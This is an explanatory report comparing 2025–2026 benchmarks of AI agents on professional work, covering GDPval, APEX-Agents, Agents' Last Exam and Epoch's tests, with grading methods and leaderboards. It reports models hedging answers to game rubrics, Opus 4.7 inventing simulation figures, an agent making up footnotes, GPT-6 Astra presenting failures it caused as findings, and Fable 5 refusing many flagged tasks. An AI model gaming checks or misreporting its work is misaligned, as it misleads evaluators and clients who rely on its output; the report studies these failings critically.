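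Patwardhan and colleagues report that the public tasks take an average of 404 minutes (about 7 hours) in their cost analysis, but 9.5 hours in their appendix, which also lists a median of 5 hours. They price each task by multiplying its hours by the occupation's median wage, which gives a median price of $175 per task.

### A stage plot for a touring band

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes the full request for one of the public tasks, which is for audio and video technicians. A band wants a stage plot, a one-page diagram that shows each venue where to put the equipment. The band has two lead singers, a guitarist, a bass player and a drummer who also sings. All five want a wedge, a floor loudspeaker that lets them hear themselves, and the lead singers also use earpieces. The bass player sometimes switches to an accordion or an acoustic guitar. The plot must show the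 equipment as icons, with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

Most of the answer follows directly from the request, including the six inputs (three vocal microphones, a speech microphone for the bass player, the accordion and the acoustic guitar) and the seven outputs (five for the wedges and two for the earpieces). Getting left and right correct is harder. "Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, which is the left side of this page, so the bass player goes on the left. The client wants the wedges numbered counterclockwise from stage right, which makes the order bass, first singer, second singer, guitar, drums. An agent that put stage right on the right of the page could produce a well-drawn plot with the band's left and right reversed.

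To grade the result, an expert from the same occupation sees the request and ranks at least two deliverables, without being told which came from an AI. A technician should quickly spot a mirrored plot. If both plots are correct, the choice may depend on which is easier to read. Experts can sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

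A comparison took over an hour on average, while evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent 11.4 minutes on a project. For the main results, each model attempted all 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take one person almost a year of full-time work, although an expert could rank several models' deliverables in one sitting.

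### From 48% to 85%

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, in September 2025. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a test on which a competitor's model beat its own.

OpenAI described the best models as approaching the quality of experts' work. Since ties count as successes, parity is a little higher than 50%. If a share t of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers would each win or tie

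(1 + t) / 2

of the time, or 55% if a tenth of comparisons are ties. Opus 4.1 was close to this level but still below it.

OpenAI appears to have last published win-or-tie rates in *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. By this measure, the best models had clearly passed the professionals. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed the Elo scores from Artificial Analysis instead, and OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra included neither measure.

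Some of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of task. OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to test whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. Other developers can do the same, and the 220 public tasks give them examples of what to train for.

A high win rate also saves less time than one might expect. OpenAI's announcement said that models complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but this excludes the time people spend checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a more realistic case, in which an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole job themselves if it isn't good enough. If H is the expert's working time, M the model's, R the review time and w the win rate, the work goes faster by a factor of

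H / (M + R + (1 − w)H).

For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes, R is 109, M is about 4.5 and w is 0.39, so the factor is 1.12. If w were GPT-5.5's 84.9% and the times stayed the same, the factor would be about 2.3. Even a model that never failed would reach only 3.6, because reviewing the work takes more than a quarter as long as doing it.

### Why the Remote Labor Index gave much lower scores

Weeks after OpenAI announced GDPval, the Remote Labor Index reported a top score of 2.5%. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval but 1.7% on the index. The gap remained in 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on the index.

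| | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median working time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median price | $175 | $200 |
| Common outputs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, drawings, audio |
| Instructions | Usually detailed, written by a professional | A client's brief, edited to be complete |
| Standard | Better than the professional's work, or a tie | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client |
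| Graders know which work is the AI's | No | Yes |

Task length is probably not the main reason results differ between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that longer projects were no harder for AI. If length were the main cause, agents should have done much better on the index's short projects than on its long ones.

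The instructions don't explain much of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index either. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified, and the stage plot task has about 500 words of instructions for a single page. This detail helps the models, since GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. But the Remote Labor Index's designers also made sure that their briefs were complete, so GDPval has only a limited advantage.

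The evidence suggests that the gap between the two benchmarks is not simply due to more lenient graders at GDPval. OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine some of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. They judged about 29% unfit for use, about 23% better than the professional's work, and nearly half acceptable but weaker. If that sample was typical, 71% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable, as was about 82% of its work overall. Judging GDPval's deliverables by whether a client could use them would therefore have widened the gap. The index's graders may have been stricter because they knew which work was the AI's, but many of the failures they recorded, such as corrupted files and unfinished videos, would be unacceptable under any standard.

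The most likely remaining explanation is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. A typical GDPval task requires one file, often a document that an agent can produce with a short program and check by looking at the pages. The Remote Labor Index leaves out most writing, and many of its projects require modeling an object or animating a scene. GDPval also has some video, audio and engineering tasks, so comparing the two benchmarks on similar projects would test this explanation directly.

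### How Artificial Analysis runs the tasks

The current version of the re-run, GDPval-AA v2.1, uses all 220 public tasks, with small repairs to some Microsoft Office files that would not open, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Every model runs in the same open-source scaffold, Stirrup, which lets it search the web, read web pages, run commands and, if it can process images, view them. The model has up to 250 turns, and in each turn it can write a message and use its tools. It then submits its files or gives up.

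Using one scaffold for every model makes the comparison cleaner than in OpenAI's original test, in which Claude ran in its consumer app and OpenAI's models ran with a different set of tools. But it may understate what a model can do in the software its developer built for it. Small changes to the set-up can affect results. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it instructions that included converting its files to images and checking them.

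Artificial Analysis compares the models' work with each other's rather than with a professional's. An AI judge sees two models' submissions for the same task, labelled A and B at random, and decides which is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 judges each comparison alone, although Artificial Analysis calls the three a panel. Gemini handles all tasks with audio or video files. The judges read documents as extracted text and page images, so they may miss faults that appear only when someone uses the file, such as a spreadsheet breaking when a number changes.

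The first comparisons pair each model with a wide range of opponents. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a close match reveals more than a predictable one. Artificial Analysis then fits Elo scores with a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for mistakes by the judges. In its usual form, if p is the chance that A's work is really better and η is the chance that the judge recognises the better work, then

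P(judge chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

Suppose a judge with η = 0.9 chooses A 60% of the time. Solving for p gives 62.5%, a lead of 89 Elo points, compared with 70 without the correction. The method therefore widens the gaps between ratings, so they no longer translate directly into shares of the judges' decisions.

Artificial Analysis now sets the scale by fixing the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the previous version anchored the scale to human professionals' work, so the ranking no longer shows how the models compare with people. Scores also can't be compared between versions. GPT-5.5 scored 1,785 in April (Artificial Analysis, 2026) but 1,494 in July under version 2.

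### The ranking in November 2026

These were the top eight entries in late November:

| Model | Developer | Elo score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 1,866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | Meta | 1,857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1,856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 1,838 | ±23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | Anthropic | 1,836 | ±22 |
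| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Anthropic | 1,830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1,809 | ±24 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | Meta | 1,770 | ±23 |

The labels "max" and "xhigh" describe how much reasoning the model does before it answers. This setting can matter more than the choice of model. Fable 5.2 scores 77 points lower at xhigh than at max, while only 36 points separate first place from sixth. The intervals of the top six all overlap. Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index by a wide margin, is sixth. Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Carbon, is 14th, and no OpenAI model is in the top 15.

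Artificial Analysis has also removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index. The index now measures knowledge work with three other tests. The most heavily weighted, AA-Briefcase, sets tasks within simulated projects that last several weeks and have thousands of source files.

### Do AI judges favour their own?

OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with those of experts. Each verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if it prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H and A are the human and automated verdicts, their agreement is

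1 − |H − A|.

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on average, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' margin. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably. It offered the grader as an experimental service and did not use it to replace experts.

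The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers. That is plausible, but low agreement doesn't show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh. Comparing the grader's average score for each model with the experts' average would show which.

The results from Artificial Analysis, however, are weak evidence against judges favouring their own developers' models. The first version of its ranking had a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the top two models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In the November ranking, models from Meta and Moonshot came second and third, although neither company has a judge on the panel. OpenAI has a judge but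 no model in the top 15. Artificial Analysis also checked the judges in its version of a legal benchmark for favouritism and found "minimal bias". But those judges were different models, and they decided whether documents met written criteria, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two documents.

A judge's bias could be too small to notice and still decide first place. Suppose Claude Opus 5 chose Anthropic's work over a rival's equally good work 59% of the time, and the other two judges were neutral. Anthropic's model would then win 53% of such comparisons, which is worth about 21 Elo points. Opus 5.5 leads Meta's model by only nine points. Artificial Analysis could remove this doubt by barring judges from assessing work by their own developers' models, although the audio and video tasks would then need a second judge.

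Using judges from three companies does not help if all three favor the same style. Style clearly affected the human experts, who preferred Opus 4.1 particularly for its formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for its accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. The text tasks came from different occupations, so layout may not fully explain the gap. Still, a judge that gave more weight to appearance than experts do would move models like Opus 4.1 up the ranking.

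OpenAI's April results and the re-run both put GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a rough comparison shows very different margins. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 84.9% against professionals and Gemini had 67.3%, which corresponds to a gap of about 175 Elo points. In version 2 of the re-run, the gap was 531 points, enough for GPT-5.5 to win about 96% of their comparisons. Gemini may have performed poorly in Stirrup, the AI judges may have been more consistent than people, or they may have rewarded something that experts care less about. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge likewise ranked models much better than it measured their success. Having experts grade a few hundred of the pairs that the AI judges have already decided would show how well the re-run's ranking can substitute for one by experts.

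## APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam: marking by written criteria and by program

In GDPval and its re-run, the score depends on which of two pieces of work a person or an AI judge prefers. Two other 2026 benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, don't use such preferences. For APEX-Agents, experts write down in advance what a correct answer must contain, and an AI judge checks each point. A program does most of the marking for Agents' Last Exam. Both methods make it cheap to test another model, but they restrict the kinds of work the benchmarks can include.

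### A simulated office

Mercor released APEX-Agents in January 2026. Professionals built its 33 "worlds", each based on a project such as an expansion strategy for a fictional wellness company (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026). They took roles such as partner or analyst, with one playing the customer, and worked on the project for five to ten days. Their emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and slide decks average 166 files per world. An agent gets all of these files and nine applications, including mail, a calendar and a tool for running code. It has no web access, so that every agent has the same information.

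The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 each for investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. They estimated that a professional would need 1.82 hours per task. To check this, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch and took 1.37 hours on average, against an estimate of 1.70 hours for those tasks. They found minor problems in 10% of the 96 tasks, and Mercor fixed them. Vidgen and colleagues report how long these experts took but not how many of them would have passed, so there is no human score to compare with the agents'.

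When APEX-Agents launched, Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) asked in *Introducing APEX-Agents* whether agents can deliver "client-ready work". Most of the tasks don't test this directly, because 422 of the 480 only require the agent to send back a message, often with a number or a short conclusion. The other 58 require it to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the three best models scored about five to seven points lower on these.

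### One task and its criterion

In one of the shortest tasks, the agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue (KVUE), a consumer health company, to two decimal places. It has to divide the share price in a valuation spreadsheet by the diluted earnings per share in a particular set of accounts. The diluted figure takes into account shares the company may have to issue later, for example to staff with stock options.

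Vidgen and colleagues don't print the figures or the rubric for this task, so those used here are invented. If the spreadsheet gives a share price of $24.00 and diluted earnings are $0.75 per share, the P/E ratio is 32.00. The rubric could then have a single criterion, "States that the P/E ratio is 32.00". An agent that used basic earnings of $0.76 instead would answer 31.58 and fail, even if it had found the right files and divided correctly.

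The 480 tasks have between one and ten criteria each, with an average of about four, and 92 have only one. Each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the agent's output. Experts include only points that are needed to complete the job, so an agent has to meet all of them to pass. In January, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, passing 24.0% of its attempts, though it met 39.5% of the criteria on average.

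Each agent attempts every task several times. If it passes cᵢ of its k attempts at task i, its score over N tasks is

Pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ/k,

which is the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a Pass@1 of 23.0%. It passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% of them all eight times. A client who can't tell which attempt is right gets little benefit from the 40.0%.

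The first AI judge was Gemini 3 Flash. For each criterion, it received the request, the agent's output and a log of the agent's changes, and decided whether the output met the criterion. Vidgen and colleagues compared 747 of its decisions with experts' decisions, and 98.5% agreed. The judge marked as unmet 4 of the 212 criteria (1.9%) that the experts considered met. If an agent has to meet every criterion and these errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria will fail about 7% of the time (1 − 0.981⁴).

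Gemini 3 Flash was also first in the ranking it judged, one point ahead of GPT-5.2. Vidgen and colleagues checked for favouritism and found that the judge had wrongly passed its own work on only one of 84 criteria. But with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 6.5%. The check makes a large bias unlikely, but it can't rule out one big enough to decide first place.

### Hedged answers and version 1.1

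A rubric that only checks whether the right answer is present can pass a reply that gives more than one answer. In the KVUE task, an agent could reply that the ratio is 32.00 with diluted earnings or 31.58 with basic earnings. This reply would meet the criterion because it contains the correct figure, but a banker would still have to work out which figure to use.

Mercor noticed in July 2026 that models were doing this often enough to raise their scores. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call it "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, and say that Mercor removed or withheld the scores of the models that did it. This probably explains why Mercor named Claude Opus 5 the new leader with only 43.5% (*Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*) after Gemini 3.5 Flash had taken first place with 49.6% (*Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*).

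Version 1.1, released on 8 September, has 240 tasks, 80 for each job. Mercor's experts audited them three times to make sure each had one correct answer. They added missing information to the files, for instance in an email stating a preference. Mercor also warned agents against hedging, and its new judge, built on a DeepSeek model, gives no credit for hedged answers. Some older models scored more than 20% lower with this judge than with one that ignored hedging.

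The new version also tests whether an agent looks for instructions missing from the request, as a new employee would have to. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the mail and chat in 93.1% of its runs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched in only about 15% of theirs, although they did much better in those runs.

On 354 hand-labelled criteria, the new judge also wrongly failed 8.0% of those that were met, up from 5.3% for the simpler judge. If it made this error at the same rate on every task, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would fail 28% of the time, and no model could score much above 72%. Some models have since scored far higher, so the judge must make fewer such errors in ordinary runs. Perhaps the labelled sample contained unusually many difficult cases.

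The revision changed scores so much that results from the two versions are not comparable. Opus 5 scored 43.5% on the original benchmark and 65.8% on version 1.1.

### The leaderboard in autumn 2026

In September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first. By late October, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page had a new leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

| Model | Pass@1 | 95% confidence interval |
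|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | ±4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | ±4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | ±5.1 |

Neighbouring models' intervals overlap throughout the table, so parts of the order are uncertain.

In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed the top three models for each job, without uncertainty intervals. Gemini 4 Neon led in consulting with 95.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon in banking with 86.9%, and Gemini 4 Argon in law with 76.7%. Fable 5.2 came third in banking with 80.9%. These scores are almost certainly pass rates, although the page doesn't label them and describes the average share of criteria met as the main measure. Eight of the nine correspond to a whole number of passes out of 320, which is 80 tasks attempted four times.

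These figures also limit how far ahead any of the three Gemini models can be overall. Neon was not in the top three for banking, so it scored at most 80.9% there and at most about 83.4% overall. By the same reasoning, Carbon scored at most 84.3% overall, so neither can be more than two points ahead of Argon's 82.4%.

Outside tests don't yet confirm this ranking. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* ranks Alibaba's Qwen4 Max first with 59.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash second with 47.1%. Gemini's score is close to the 49.6% that Mercor reported before the revision, which suggests that Artificial Analysis still uses the original tasks. Reasoning settings and software versions also affect scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used APEX-Agents tasks to compare ways of giving agents tools, and warned that its scores are not directly comparable with Mercor's for these reasons.

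The full task set for Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* appears to be public. Its dataset page lists all 240 tasks with their reference answers, and anyone who accepts the conditions can download them. Mercor also describes the entire dataset as open on its leaderboard page, but says further down that the full task set is private "so that models can't be trained on it". Public tasks let outsiders check the grading, but models could also be trained on them, so a 95% score here is weaker evidence of ability than the same score on private tasks.

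### What Mercor sells

On its *Off-the-shelf data* page, Mercor offers AI developers more than 50,000 tasks to license and advertises APEX Agents among the datasets. The newsletter page that shows the leaderboard also advertises training data for sale from the team behind the benchmark.

Mercor (2026) has also used the benchmark to test its product. It gave Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, 874 tasks set in 50 worlds, and the two companies measured how much a model trained on them improved on APEX-Agents. None of those tasks or worlds appear in the benchmark, but they are the same kind of exercise as the benchmark's tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to work at a real bank or law firm.

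Mercor has no obvious reason to grade one customer's model more generously than another's, and it has published its rubrics and grading code. Its choice of tasks is a greater concern. Mercor benefits from a benchmark that resembles the training data it sells, because low scores show developers that they need better data and higher scores after training show that Mercor's data works. It could help readers by marking which developers on the leaderboard have licensed this kind of data.

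### When another model answers

A model's leaderboard score can also include work done by another model. Anthropic screened requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered any flagged requests. Through the API, which most evaluators used, Fable 5 refused them, and the evaluator could either send them to Opus 4.8 or count them as failures.

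Counting refusals as failures made little difference to some of Fable 5's scores but lowered others sharply. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluator Vals AI gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% with help from Opus 4.8 and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The higher figure is useful to customers who have set up the fallback, and the lower one to customers who need Fable 5 itself to answer.

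Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and restored it in July with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor ran the model on its software test, APEX-SWE, both before the withdrawal and after the re-release. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reported a score of 65.5% ±6.2 in June, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported 54.8% after the re-release.

| | June | After re-release |
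|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, all tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Diagnosing faults in running systems | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults, probably because this work can look like preparation for a cyberattack. Banking, law and consulting tasks rarely look like that, so the APEX-Agents score barely changed.

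Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE. If the tasks it took over from Fable 5 had been of average difficulty for both models, it would have had to handle about half of the benchmark's tasks to lower Fable 5's score by 10.7 points. Fable 5 still ranked first after the re-release, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 20 points to 9.5. The filter would have moved Fable 5 out of first place if another model had originally been less than 10.7 points behind.

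### Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses no human graders and mostly avoids AI judges. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from radiology to game design. Of these, 150 are public, 1,017 are private, and the other 323 were still awaiting quality control at launch.

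More than 250 experts contributed, typically by submitting a past project that had taken them days or weeks. Engineers then turned each project into a set of input files, a virtual computer with the right software, and a program that marks the result. The agent has up to five hours and can't see the folder containing the reference files. Sun and colleagues group the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term has tasks that agents can already partly do, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks.

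| Agent at launch | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 32.1% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.7% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |

These are the shares of tasks on which the agent got full marks. Most agents passed none of the 38 hardest tasks, and the few that scored 2.6% passed one. These zeros are less striking because Sun and colleagues seem to have sorted the tasks partly by how well agents did on them. Scores that include partial marks were higher. GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 11.2% on the hardest tasks without completing any.

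Fable 5's 22.0% again includes work by Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in, and says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. These figures are not quite consistent, because the two rates average 22.0% only if Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 15% of tasks rather than 35%. Fable 5 ranked below GPT-5.5 and cost about $2,400 to run, compared with $570 for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

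Scores have roughly doubled since then. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed these five agents at the top:

| Model | Tasks passed (of 122) | Pass rate | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56 | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 53 | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 51 | 41.8% | 69.8% |

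The counts are the pass rates multiplied by 122. Only five tasks separate first place from fifth, and the page gives no confidence intervals. Part of the rise since June comes from the new set of tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the previous version, which Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page has archived. The current table doesn't divide scores by tier, so it is unclear whether agents can now do the hardest tasks. Even if all 38 are still in the set, Gemini's 56 passes could all be from the other 84.

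Snorkel AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, helps fund the benchmark and employs two of the paper's organisers. Snorkel's interest is similar to Mercor's, though a university group leads the project.

### What a program can check

One group of tasks involves writing instructions for a computer-controlled milling machine that cuts a part out of a block of material. The marking program first simulates the cutting. If the tool hits something it should not, the agent gets zero, however good the rest of its work is. Otherwise, the program compares 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part with the expert's version and calculates

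score = 0.70 × f(0.3 mm) + 0.30 × f(2.0 mm),

where f(d) is the share of points within a distance d of the correct surface. If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 98% within 2 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.294, or about 0.85. That raises the agent's average mark but doesn't count as a pass.

Sun and colleagues apply the same approach to other kinds of files. A program can compare a financial table with the correct values, run submitted code on hidden test data, or replay a game with a fixed series of moves and check that it ends in the right state. In the published task code, 93.2% of the task types use only such checks. The rest, mostly involving images and videos, use an AI judge that must answer narrow questions, such as whether a game map has the same layout as the original. A program then combines the answers into a mark. Sun and colleagues reject any task that could be marked only by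 asking a model whether the result looks right.

This rule excludes a lot of creative work. Sun and colleagues call "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable because there is no correct game to compare the result with, though reproducing an existing game is suitable. The Remote Labor Index's animated advertisement for the tree-care company would also be excluded, unless the agent had to copy a finished video. Agents' Last Exam covers many more fields than the index, but only the work in each field that has a checkable answer.

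The marking can also differ from what a client would want. In one task, the agent has to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score and a MIDI file, which stores the notes for playback by software. Pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the layout for 10% each. But the agent gets zero unless it also submits a screenshot of the score in a notation program. A conductor would accept an accurate score without the screenshot. The marking is also lenient about layout, since a score with every note right but a very poor layout could earn 90%.

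Partial marks can reward work that a client would find unacceptable. In a simulation of molten plastic filling a mould, Opus 4.7 had to report pressures, forces and times to within 1% of the expert's results. It set up the software correctly but estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from a completed simulation, and it still scored 0.48. An engineer who found invented figures in the report would probably discard the whole report.

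Agents can also earn marks by guessing. In one radiology task, the agent must decide for each of nine chest X-rays which of two readers marked the diseased area better. An agent that guessed at random would get each case right half the time, but would get all nine right only once in 512 attempts on average. Guessing therefore inflates the average mark much more than the pass rate, which is a reason to treat Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% pass rate as its main result rather than its 77.4% average mark.

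### Compared with human graders

The clearest advantage of both methods is their low cost. Version 1.1 of APEX-Agents has 955 criteria, so marking three attempts at every task takes 2,865 decisions. At a minute each, that would take an expert about 48 hours for every new model, and an AI judge can do it for much less. Agents' Last Exam takes more work to set up, because engineers have to write a marking program for each type of task, but marking another model then costs almost nothing. Running the agents is still expensive, and Opus 5.5 used an estimated $1,340 of computation on the archived version.

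A program also gives the same file the same mark every time, and anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation. AI judges are less stable. Sun and colleagues avoid them partly because a new version of the judge could change the ranking even if the agents' work stayed the same. Human graders are not perfectly consistent either, and Bennett and colleagues found their new judge more accurate than the average of three independent people when measured against Mercor's own labels. But if a program's reference file contains an error, it marks every model wrongly without warning, whereas when two people disagree about a deliverable, the evaluator knows that something needs checking.

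Neither benchmark has someone look at the whole result and decide whether to accept it. The Remote Labor Index gave up rubrics for this reason. A legal memo could make all four points in its rubric and also cite a court case that does not exist. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey, a memo with a serious fabrication gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. But a memo could still meet every criterion and be too long, badly organised or rude to the client.

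Mercor could measure how much this matters by asking practising bankers, lawyers and consultants to review a random sample of the answers that passed. If the reviewers would send back a fifth of the sample, Gemini 4 Argon's 82.4% would correspond to about 66% usable work. They should also review some of the failures, since an answer can fail a strict rubric and still please a client.

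## The Epoch Automation Reports: an employer tests AI on its own work

In the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests models on its own work, where it already knows what it would accept from its staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. It ran another test in November.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

The series grew out of an experiment in which Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate parts of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three tasks that he chose because they mattered in his work and seemed difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted a task as done only if he would use the result, and none of the three met that standard.

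Ho first asked Claude Code to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than 40 parameters. The agent built a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the official model's, and it lacked the feature for comparing settings. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a newsletter article from survey data Ho supplied. He gave it about 40 comments over two rounds but still found so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten the article from scratch.

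The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. The work is dull and takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, and Ho feared that it would send the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

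Ho argued that developers and researchers need benchmarks they can run quickly and often, which limits them to tidy tasks with clear answers. He was willing to give up some rigour to test messier work, and the loss was considerable because he chose the tasks, ran the agents and judged the results himself.

He gave AI a 10% chance of completing the website task on its first try by the end of 2026, 5% for the article (after two rounds of comments) and 10% for publishing. He expected the chances to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

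### Eleven tasks and a new hire's information

Mantell and Stewart list five areas that the October test covered: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

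Epoch graded the work with rubrics, as Mercor does for APEX-Agents, but based the rubric items on the standard it expects of its own employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, with an average of 65%. The leading closed models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to interpret results or learn a pattern from examples. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

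Two of the areas, data tools and research reports, resemble Ho's first two tasks. The best models still fell short eight months after his experiment, so his low odds for 2026 look reasonable so far. The comparison is loose, though, because his forecast for the article allowed for feedback and the October models got none.

### Two charts and an experiment

Epoch removed the task of generating a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 did it well enough. Hong and colleagues found that the model made an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

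The same model failed at a related job, designing a graphic, even though Epoch gave it many examples of the house style. Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered with information to communicate effectively, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. This job was probably harder because someone who asks for a basic chart has already decided what it should show, while a designer has to decide what to leave out. The examples show the results of such decisions but not the reasons for them.

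GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a research task that required it to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study. Astra set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce in one run. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and in 22% of the runs the model reached the limit before it gave an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setting had caused them.

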